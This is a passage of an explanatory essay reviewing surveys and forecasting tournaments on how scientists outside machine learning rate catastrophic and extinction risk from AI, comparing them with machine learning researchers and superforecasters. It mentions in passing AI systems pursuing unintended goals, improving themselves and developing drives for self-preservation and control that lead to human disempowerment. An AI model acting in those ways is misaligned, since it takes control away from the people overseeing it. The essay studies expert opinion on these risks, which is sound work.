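# What scientists outside machine learning believe about catastrophic AI risk: the survey evidence

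## What the surveys measure and who counts as an outside scientist

Many of the researchers and executives who build advanced AI systems warn that these could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. They say people might use AI to design pathogens or run cyberattacks, or an AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build stronger versions of itself before humans can understand them. There is partial evidence on whether economists, biologists, physicists and other scientists who do not build AI think any of this could cause a catastrophe. It comes from surveys, forecasting tournaments, expert panels and signed statements, most of it since 2022.

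People dispute what the survey evidence shows, partly because few pollsters have asked these scientists directly about catastrophic AI risk. Some large polls cover chatbots in the laboratory or threats to research funding, but disliking what chatbots do to journals doesn't imply any view about extinction. Even careful questioning has not produced agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and skilled generalist forecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, and that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

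A survey can record what scientists believe about the odds of AI killing off humanity without a scientific method for determining those odds. Axios correctly points out that no such method exists, but a biologist can still believe the odds are 2%, even if she has little basis for that estimate.

What scientists outside machine learning believe about catastrophic AI risk matters to people who try to recruit them into AI safety work, which is research on how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. An epidemiologist who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible needs an argument that it could happen. One who puts the chance at 2% but works on influenza may need a problem that suits her skills, or a grant. One who has never been asked may have no settled view, and a recruiter who mistakes that for disbelief will argue against a position she doesn't hold.

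### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a biologist puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2%, and four people try to find out what she thinks.

Suppose a survey asks a scientist for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by a given date, and she answers 2%. Only a question that asks for a probability fully records her belief, and her answer can be compared with other people's if they were asked about the same event and date. Her figure should be higher if the question is about the death of at least a tenth of humanity, because almost every path to extinction involves that many deaths, and some disasters would kill that many without causing extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that wording can also shift answers in expert surveys generally.

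Another survey uses a five-point scale of concern. If the biologist thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone, she could honestly tick "extremely concerned", because 2% of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths, or "slightly", because there is a 98% chance that it won't happen. Her rating combines how likely she thinks the event is, how bad it would be and how readily she worries, so nobody can work out the 2% from it. Questions about general attitudes to AI are an even less direct measure of that estimate. When the journal Nature polled 1,907 scientists in 2026, it asked whether they felt positive or negative about AI, what AI was doing to science and how often they used the tools. The biologist could feel negative about AI simply because a chatbot garbled her data.

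Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction. If she is asked in a survey what worries her most about AI, she may say fabricated papers, because she reviews one every month. Her answer leaves out the 2%. A survey of a thousand biologists with her views could therefore show nobody naming extinction, and so could a survey of a thousand biologists who think extinction is impossible.

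In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put this kind of open question to several thousand people who had published AI papers, and did not ask for a probability. Karanam, a member of the same University College London team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The survey question doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows what comes to mind first, and a person can be quite concerned about something that comes fourth.

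O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the doubt and variety that are normal in science. They have a point. An answer of 2% does not show whether a biologist has thought about the question for a year or for ten seconds, and it leaves no room for a worry that the questionnaire omits. Their open question captures those worries, which makes it a good way to find out which harms researchers would like to talk about, but it is a poor way to find out whether they expect a catastrophe.

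Answers to a "most important" question also depend on its scope. Owens, White and Chu (2026), in *Findings from the 2026 Cross-Society Survey*, asked members of physics, astronomy and related societies to pick up to three of the most important issues facing "the science and engineering enterprise" from a list that included AI, climate change and federal funding. A physicist who picked AI may have been thinking of its effect on peer review. A follow-up question asked those who picked AI whether it could be beneficial or detrimental to "our future", or both, but not how severe any harm would be.

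The fourth person hands the biologist a statement to sign. Hundreds of prominent people signed one in 2023, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduces its text, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. She could well sign, since 2% is a lot for an event of that kind, but so could colleagues who put the probability at 40% or 0.5%. A signature therefore shows public support for a claim about priorities and gives at most a hint of the signer's probability. A missing signature shows less, because she may not have seen the statement or may dislike signing public letters.

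*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison of two of these forms. Experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each AI risk they knew about. Every expert also chose three top concerns from the full list of 24 risks. The two rankings agreed only in part. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. This suggests that one kind of answer should not be substituted for the other, although the comparison is imperfect because the experts rated severity only within their own specialities but chose their concerns from the full list.

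### What the numbers refer to

The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) finds no single crisp definition of a global catastrophic risk, and surveys define "catastrophe" very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). That wave defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which is over 800 million people at today's population. Saeri and colleagues count an event as catastrophic if it causes more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A cyberattack that caused $200 billion in damage and no deaths would be catastrophic by their definition but not by LEAP's. The same LEAP wave also asked about a much smaller "major harm event",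 set at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused event above a stated threshold of harm, and a percentage means little without that threshold. AI extinction risk is narrower. It is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or leaves only a few thousand survivors, by a stated date. The XPT set the threshold at a population below 5,000.

Existential risk is broader than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* repeats the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. A permanent global tyranny would qualify even if humanity survived. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), one of the most quoted surveys of machine learning researchers, was run by the research group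 AI Impacts. One version of its question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely but expects machines to end up in charge could therefore give a high probability. The slang term p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI ends in existential catastrophe, is even less precise, since people seldom attach a date or a definition to it.

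A conditional forecast is a probability that someone gives on the assumption that something else happens. Suppose our biologist sees a 20% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and an 80% chance of slow progress. She puts extinction by 2100 at 6% if progress is rapid and at 1% if it is slow. Her overall figure is then

0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 1% = 2%.

All three numbers are hers, but a newspaper that reported her conditional 6% as her overall estimate of the risk would triple that estimate. Conditional questions are useful because they separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what it would do, which a single number combines. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses them for that purpose, with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, though its outcomes are growth, employment and inequality rather than mass death.

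According to their paper, most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others earned it on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters are thus generalists with a record on fairly short-range questions. A domain expert is a specialist in the risk under discussion, so a virologist in the XPT is a domain expert on pandemics but a layperson on AI.

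The last pair of terms is the mean and the median. If five scientists put AI extinction risk at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is the middle answer, 1%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 66.1 / 5, or about 13.2%. Four of the five scientists are well below the mean because one person's answer accounts for nine-tenths of the total. If that person had answered 10% instead, the mean would be about 3.2% and the median would still be 1%.

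The median shows what a typical member believes, but not how much the group disagrees. Five scientists who all answered 1% would have the same median as this group, in which one scientist thinks extinction is more likely than not. Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right has a reason to use the mean. For a divided group, the share of people above some level is often more informative than either. Here, two in five answered 5% or more.

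### Where the outside group ends

An outside scientist is a researcher whose main field is not machine learning or AI, which includes economists and other social scientists. A machine learning researcher publishes on learning systems or builds them. Researchers are classified by their current work, not their degrees or prizes. Geoffrey Hinton therefore counts as a machine learning researcher, even though he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

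Economists who study AI count as outside scientists, but only just. They study AI's effects on wages and output rather than how to train a model, but they follow AI for a living, so their opinions may be a bad guide to those of an economist who works on pensions. Of the 69 economists in the final sample of Karger and colleagues' economic survey, 24 came from the group working on AI, 43 from research on growth and technological change, and two from a list of especially well-known names. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mixture. Only 68 of its 339 founding experts, who came from industry, academia and policy, were economists, so its median for "experts" mostly reflects the answers of non-economists.

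Physicists who use neural networks are harder to place. One who uses a network to sort particle collisions is an outside scientist, but one who publishes new training methods is not, and many people do both. O'Donovan and colleagues found their respondents through papers in four AI-related categories of an online preprint repository, which brought in scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. They compared worries by gender and type of employer, among other things, but not by home discipline. Their totals therefore describe mostly AI researchers, with an unknown share of outside scientists. The physics societies have some members who may not count as outside scientists, but this is a much smaller problem. Of those who answered Owens and colleagues' question on secondary identities, 3% chose data scientist and 2% computer science.

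Philosophers of AI count as outsiders because they don't train models, although "scientist" is a loose term for them. They tend to appear in panels on AI risk, which select people by experience rather than discipline. Saeri and colleagues admitted anyone with two years in a relevant role, such as a university post with a focus on AI governance or risk, or with three substantive research contributions on the subject. An ethicist, a lawyer and a machine learning engineer could all qualify, so the results are evidence about people who work on AI risk, whatever their training.

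That leaves specialists in existential risk, many of whom belong to no laboratory science. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the XPT as a meeting of 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and about 15 of those experts were generalists in existential risk. These specialists technically meet the definition of outside scientists, but they make more sense as a comparison group, alongside superforecasters and machine learning researchers, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it. They may be right, and they have probably thought about the question longer than anyone else, but their answers don't represent the views of biologists or economists at large.

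Four of the eight main surveys included a question about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and none of those four sampled working scientists in general.

| Survey | Year of survey | Population | Respondents | Probability of AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Domain experts on several risks; superforecasters | 169 | Yes: death of over 10% of humanity; extinction |
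| ESPAI, AI Impacts | 2023 | Machine learning researchers | 2,778 | Yes: extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI papers, some from other fields | 4,260 | No: greatest worry |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | 272 | Yes: over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or equivalent |
| Karger and colleagues, economic survey | 2025–26 | Economists; AI experts; superforecasters; public | 69; 52; 38; 401 | No: economic outcomes |
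| LEAP wave 9, Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | AI experts, including economists; superforecasters; public | 339 experts at the panel's founding | Yes: death of over 10% of humanity |
| Nature | 2026 | Scientists in 75 nations | 1,907 | No: attitudes and use of tools |
| Owens and colleagues | 2026 | Members of physical science societies | 2,249 | No: most important issues for science |

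## Machine learning researchers as the comparison group

A biologist's 2% estimate of catastrophic AI risk looks high or low only in comparison with other estimates, and the largest collection of those comes from machine learning researchers. These researchers know how the systems work, but most have no record as forecasters, and their careers depend on the field. Comparing their answers with those of outside scientists can help show which group is more worried, but not which is right.

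### The 5% median

The most quoted figure is 5%, from the ESPAI of October 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes it as a rerun of surveys from 2016 and 2022, with nearly identical questions. Katja Grace, who leads the series, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post from October 2025. Her team tried to contact everyone who had published at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found contact details for around 20,000 people, all of whom they invited. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people who fear extinction had no obvious extra reason to open it. The team paid respondents, typically $50, and 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those invited.

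Nearly all respondents answered two kinds of question about the worst outcomes. One asked for the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in one of three randomly assigned versions. The median answer was 5% for every question except one version of the second, where it was 10%. The means were much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. Roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

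ESPAI's 5% figure for AI researchers covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it would be a mistake to report it as a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts concedes that it can't separate the two, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, since some respondents wrote in about other outcomes. The AI experts in the XPT, by contrast, gave probabilities for extinction by a fixed date, so their figures could differ from ESPAI's even if the two groups agree.

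The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and in 2022. AI Impacts counts this consistency in the survey's favour, and it does make a chance result unlikely. But it could also count against the survey, because the median did not move between 2016 and 2023 while language models advanced from systems that wrote barely coherent paragraphs to ChatGPT. Researchers may have weighed the new evidence and found that it cancelled out, or 5% may be the number people give when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

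AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 Grace still listed the results as "coming soon". The 5% figure therefore reflects what researchers thought in autumn 2023 and is a poor guide to what they think now.

### An open question instead

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024, extracted the names of 165,226 authors and emailed a random 99,516 of them, offering no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and produced 4,260 usable responses from people working in 92 countries. Three-quarters of respondents said that their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

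The full paper appeared in March 2026, but it reports opinions given nearly two years earlier. When Tech Brew (2025) covered the first results in April 2025, it noted that the answers already predated reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before replying.

The question that made the headlines, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 answers. The team first tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts automatically, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned every answer to up to three of them. Karanam, who did most of this work, accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The table gives the five most common worries, followed by the five categories closest to an AI catastrophe.

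| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. How small that group looks depends partly on where the coders drew their lines. As Karanam notes, more people worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI, meaning whether such systems will do what humans want. The coders also kept "disempowerment" apart from existential risk, although ESPAI's main question puts permanent disempowerment and extinction together. Adding up the last five rows gives 12%, which is an upper limit, because one answer could carry several of these codes. It is a generous limit too.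 The paper's example of an answer about advanced AI is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which is hardly a cry of alarm. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

Some answers in the top row could also be about catastrophes. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might well write "bad actors", and the coders would file that under malicious use, along with deepfake scams. Karanam found that few respondents said what kind of misuse they meant, so nobody can tell how many had catastrophes in mind.

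### How both results can be true

ESPAI's 5% is the median probability that respondents gave, while UCL's 3% is the share of respondents who worried most about this risk. If every researcher put the risk at 5% but worried most about fake videos, the ESPAI figure would be 5% and the UCL figure would be 0%.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose 3% of researchers are certain of doom and the other 97% think it impossible. The median estimate is 0%, but 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry. Readers therefore can't infer either figure from the other.

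The results don't contradict each other, but the gap between them is still odd. If four in ten researchers really believe the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, we would expect more than a few per cent to mention it when asked about their worries. Part of the gap could arise because most versions of the ESPAI question set no deadline, and it is easy not to worry about a disaster two centuries away. The surveys also drew on different lists of researchers, and news in the several months between them may have changed some views.

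The most likely explanation is that many ESPAI respondents had not thought much about the probabilities they gave. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence, as AI Impacts argues, that the headline number was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond. But it also means that a researcher can give 5% when the subject has, in the words of the questionnaire, "come up in conversation a few times", and a biologist who has thought about it even less can give a number just as easily.

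UCL respondents were positive about AI overall. According to Tech Brew, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. These answers also don't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, since a person can expect large benefits in medicine and education and still think there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe.

### Should anyone ask for a probability?

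O'Donovan and colleagues object to the false precision of a single figure, and they point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs ESPAI. They also draw on an idea from the sociology of technology, that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. On this view, asking a researcher for a single figure pushes her to sound surer than she is.

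That idea matters for outside scientists because they are one step away from machine learning research. If it holds for AI, a chemist should be more certain about the risk than a machine learning researcher, whether the chemist thinks it is high or low. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the idea, but they compared AI researchers with the British public, not with chemists, and did not measure how certain anyone was about catastrophe.

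Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar complaints about ESPAI from critics including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. It also quoted Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it. The critics think such questions promote the idea of an existential threat, and that speculation about the far future distracts from harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy.

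AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway. The first is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if it were true. Thousands of answers with a median of 5% show that it is false, however poor the individual guesses may be. The second is that governments can't avoid guessing. A minister who decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it has to assume something about how harmful it will be, even if she never writes down a figure. AI Impacts would rather she heard the guesses of well-informed people than relied on her own unspoken one. It calls the guesses rough estimates and says that the right response is often more careful study.

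Both sides agree that AI researchers can't predict the future, but they disagree about whether an unreliable estimate is better than none. The UCL team has a strong case against using the estimates as forecasts, because a median of off-the-cuff answers can look far more reliable than it is. But AI Impacts has the better argument when the goal is to learn what researchers believe, because a list of their top worries doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

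O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL infer from researchers' worries that they tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The team left AGI undefined, so some of the 51% may have meant something modest by it, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the "normal technology" reading. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were slightly more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful machines evidently doesn't make most researchers afraid of them.

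Each team has also criticized the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that ESPAI leaves no room for other ways of framing risk. That is fair about the extinction question but less so about the whole questionnaire, in which half the respondents rated dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. AI Impacts objects that the UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of its completed surveys. According to the UCL paper, this is because the team kept only those from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

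### Do the worried know more?

Neither survey explains why one researcher says 0% and another 50%. Field tried to find out with a much smaller survey of 111 people, most of them academics and about a tenth AI safety researchers. Most invitations went to authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The safety researchers came largely from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also took part in. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, so the results measure attitudes, not probabilities.

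Field found that people who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view believe that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

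Field's description of these as two distinct worldviews is too strong. Some 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements, and they don't fit neatly into either camp. Their position is sensible, because a person can think the loudest warnings are exaggerated and still want competent people working on the problem.

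The finding that has attracted the most interest concerns how well participants knew ideas from AI safety. Field found that about 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among participants who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

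Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squared, that means familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in answers. The strongest correlation, between knowing about the same concept and answers to the off-switch statement, was −0.30, or 9% of the variation. For the most direct of the nine statements, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the correlations with the three safety concepts were all close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.09.

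Even the weak correlations could have another cause, since people who already worry about AI may read about it and learn the vocabulary that way. The safety researchers may also account for much of the pattern, because they knew the terms and were far less inclined than everyone else to call the risks overstated. There were only about ten of them, but in a sample this size, that many people at one extreme can change a correlation substantially.

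Field also tested whether a short reading would change participants' views. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result doesn't show that arguments fail to persuade researchers, though it gives a recruiter some reason to doubt that one good essay will change a sceptical physicist's mind.

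### Wanting to slow down

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. Sandle interprets this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners.

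A majority in favor of slowing down can't update ESPAI's 5% figure, because it doesn't show how high the respondents think the risk is. A researcher who puts extinction at 0.1% might want a slower pace because of unemployment, or because her own university can't keep up with the companies. Another might put it at 20% and oppose any slowdown because she expects a less careful country to take the lead. The weight of the result also depends on how the pollsters found their respondents and what choices they offered, which the headline percentage doesn't show.

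Unease about speed was also common well before 2026. When Field asked when people should build AGI, 42% of participants chose "eventually, but not soon" and 7% chose never. In the UCL survey, according to Tech Brew, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. Opposing the fastest possible development is a milder position than wanting a slowdown, and Field asked about AGI rather than today's frontier models, so these results can't establish whether support for a slowdown has grown.

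## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In the XPT, AI experts, superforecasters and specialists in pandemics, nuclear war and climate change all estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament is the fullest comparison so far between people who work on AI and scientists who study other dangers. The median estimate was 2% among the specialists in other dangers, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

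People usually quote the 3% and the 0.38%, but neither figure comes from scientists outside machine learning. The confusion arises because the Forecasting Research Institute's tables on AI use "domain expert" to mean only the 30 or so AI experts. The experts' 6% median for extinction from any cause is also confusing. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped run the tournament, first gives the 6% correctly but later misremembers it as the AI figure.

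### How the tournament worked

In 2021, Karger, an economist, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity, and people were quoting his numbers widely because there were few others. Karger could find only one survey from a conference, where people had quickly written down their guesses, and a few reports that each gave one person's view. The definitions of AI risk in this literature ranged from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. His team spent about six months writing its own definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long.

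The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, swaps the two numbers by mistake.) In the first of four stages, participants worked alone, giving probabilities and, if they were willing, written reasons. In the second, they discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and in the third the organisers merged these into mixed teams. The teams produced team forecasts and wrote wiki pages that set out the best argument for their median, the best arguments for higher and lower numbers, and any remaining disagreements. Participants first saw another team's arguments in the fourth stage, before they settled on a final forecast.

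The tournament's funders feared that a long written debate about how a pathogen could kill everyone might help somebody build one, so the organisers left the subject out. Participants instead gave their probabilities for that risk in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons.

Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult, especially when one possible outcome is human extinction. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and was scored on those predictions. For example, a virologist whose own answer was 2% might predict 4% for the experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. She would score well if the two groups said 3% and 0.4%, and her own 2% would not affect the score.

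Some evidence suggests that the method works. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to it and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But the researchers could only check this on questions with known answers, and nobody knows whether the result holds for questions about the end of the century. The method also gave the virologist only an indirect incentive to get her own 2% right, though that is the figure reported in the tables.

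Participants could also earn a bonus for persuasion if they wrote reasons that swayed others and predicted other people's forecasts well. They had months to reconsider their own forecasts, while colleagues tried to change them. This was a serious attempt to make people think before they answered, compared with a questionnaire that takes a few minutes. AI Impacts' respondents could give 5% after barely considering the subject.

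### Who the experts were

The 80 experts included 32 on AI, 14 on biological risk and about 15 generalists in existential risk. The remaining 19 or so worked on nuclear weapons or climate change, and Karger puts the nuclear group at around ten. Perhaps 33 of the 80 were therefore outside scientists in the ordinary sense.

According to Williams, who wrote up the forecasts on biological risk, the organisers recruited participants by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. They also posted an invitation on the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often conclude that reducing existential risk is a strong candidate. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements.

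This recruitment shaped the sample. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In reply to a reader's question, Williams agreed that the biological experts were probably more worried about extinction than, say, the people who attend the Global Health Security Conference. She added that it is unclear what a representative list of such experts would look like.

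Of the 14 biological experts in the XPT, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Six specialised in health security, two in technology policy and two in forecasting infectious disease. Only four worked in computational biology, synthetic biology or bioengineering. The XPT therefore offers little evidence of what laboratory biologists think about AI extinction, since it included at most a handful of them, all of whom had volunteered to spend months debating existential risk.

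### The final forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast, with the number of respondents in brackets. The row for specialists in other risks comes from *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023), which gives their median only for extinction by 2100.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: over 10% of humanity dead within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
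| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: population below 5,000 | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Specialists in other risks (about 33) | – | – | 2% |

The figure of 33 is an estimate. Mandel counts 48 experts outside AI, including the generalists in existential risk, whom the Forecasting Research Institute treats as a separate group. The 2% median probably excludes these generalists, which would make it the median of the specialists in biology, nuclear weapons and climate.

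Those specialists were much closer to the AI experts than to the superforecasters, with a median two-thirds of the AI experts' and about five times the superforecasters'. This is some evidence against the views that only people who work on AI worry about it causing extinction, and that a good general education in risk is enough to remove the worry. However, the organisers recruited both kinds of expert partly through the same organisations, so the two groups may agree because they came from the same social circle.

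Another reason for caution is that 912 college graduates, whom the organisers surveyed separately, also gave a median of 2%. Mandel takes this agreement between experts and the public as a sign that AI extinction is a pressing concern for both, though he concedes that the reason for it is unclear. 2% may simply be what educated people write when they think something is unlikely but possible, and the graduates' answers to a similar question changed enormously when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. The specialists' 2% still deserves more weight, because they had thought about the question for longer.

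The relative gap between AI experts and superforecasters was widest for the near future. The AI experts' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. Some of this is an artefact of very small numbers. A forecast of 0.0001% is one in a million, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell that from one in a hundred thousand on a question like this. In the interview, Karger says that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how best to elicit very low probabilities.

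Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%. But they gave AI a higher chance of causing human extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

### Do specialists inflate their own field's risk?

Specialists gave higher median estimates of the chance that their own risk would cause extinction by 2100 than other people did. One would expect this whether studying a risk leads people to overrate it or people choose a field because they already think the danger is large. Nuclear specialists, for example, might differ from other people for either reason.

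| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |

Comparing domain experts with superforecasters doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because experts of every kind in the XPT were more pessimistic than superforecasters. The ratios combine the effect of being the sort of expert who joined the tournament with the effect of judging one's own field. For AI, we can roughly separate the two using the 2% median from specialists in other risks. That is about five times the superforecasters' median, while the AI experts' median is only one and a half times that of the other specialists. Most of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts therefore has nothing to do with expertise in AI.

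The ratio of 84 for pathogens is weaker evidence than it seems that biological specialists inflate their own risk. Their 1.01% comes from only seven people, because half of the 14 biological experts did not complete the final survey. It is also the sum of two medians, one for engineered pathogens and one for natural ones, which may differ from the median of the sums. Finally, Williams reports that every type of expert group ranked biological extinction below both AI and nuclear extinction, which does not fit well with estimates of 1.01% from biological specialists and 0.55% from nuclear specialists.

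Specialists in other risks gave a pooled median of 2% for extinction from AI, well above the nuclear specialists' 0.55% for nuclear extinction and about twice the biological specialists' figure for pathogens. Taken at face value, this means they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than the risks they studied. Mandel makes a similar observation about the AI experts, whose figure for AI is just over five times the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons. But both comparisons are between different groups of people. The nuclear specialists could have put AI at 0.5%, below their figure for nuclear extinction, while the climate specialists pulled the pooled median up to 2%.

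The tournament can't show whether climate specialists are unusually pessimistic about their own field, because the organisers did not ask for the probability of extinction from climate change. Climate experts had told them in pilot interviews that this probability was extremely low and that the harm would come too slowly to meet the five-year threshold for a catastrophe.

### Disagreement inside the groups

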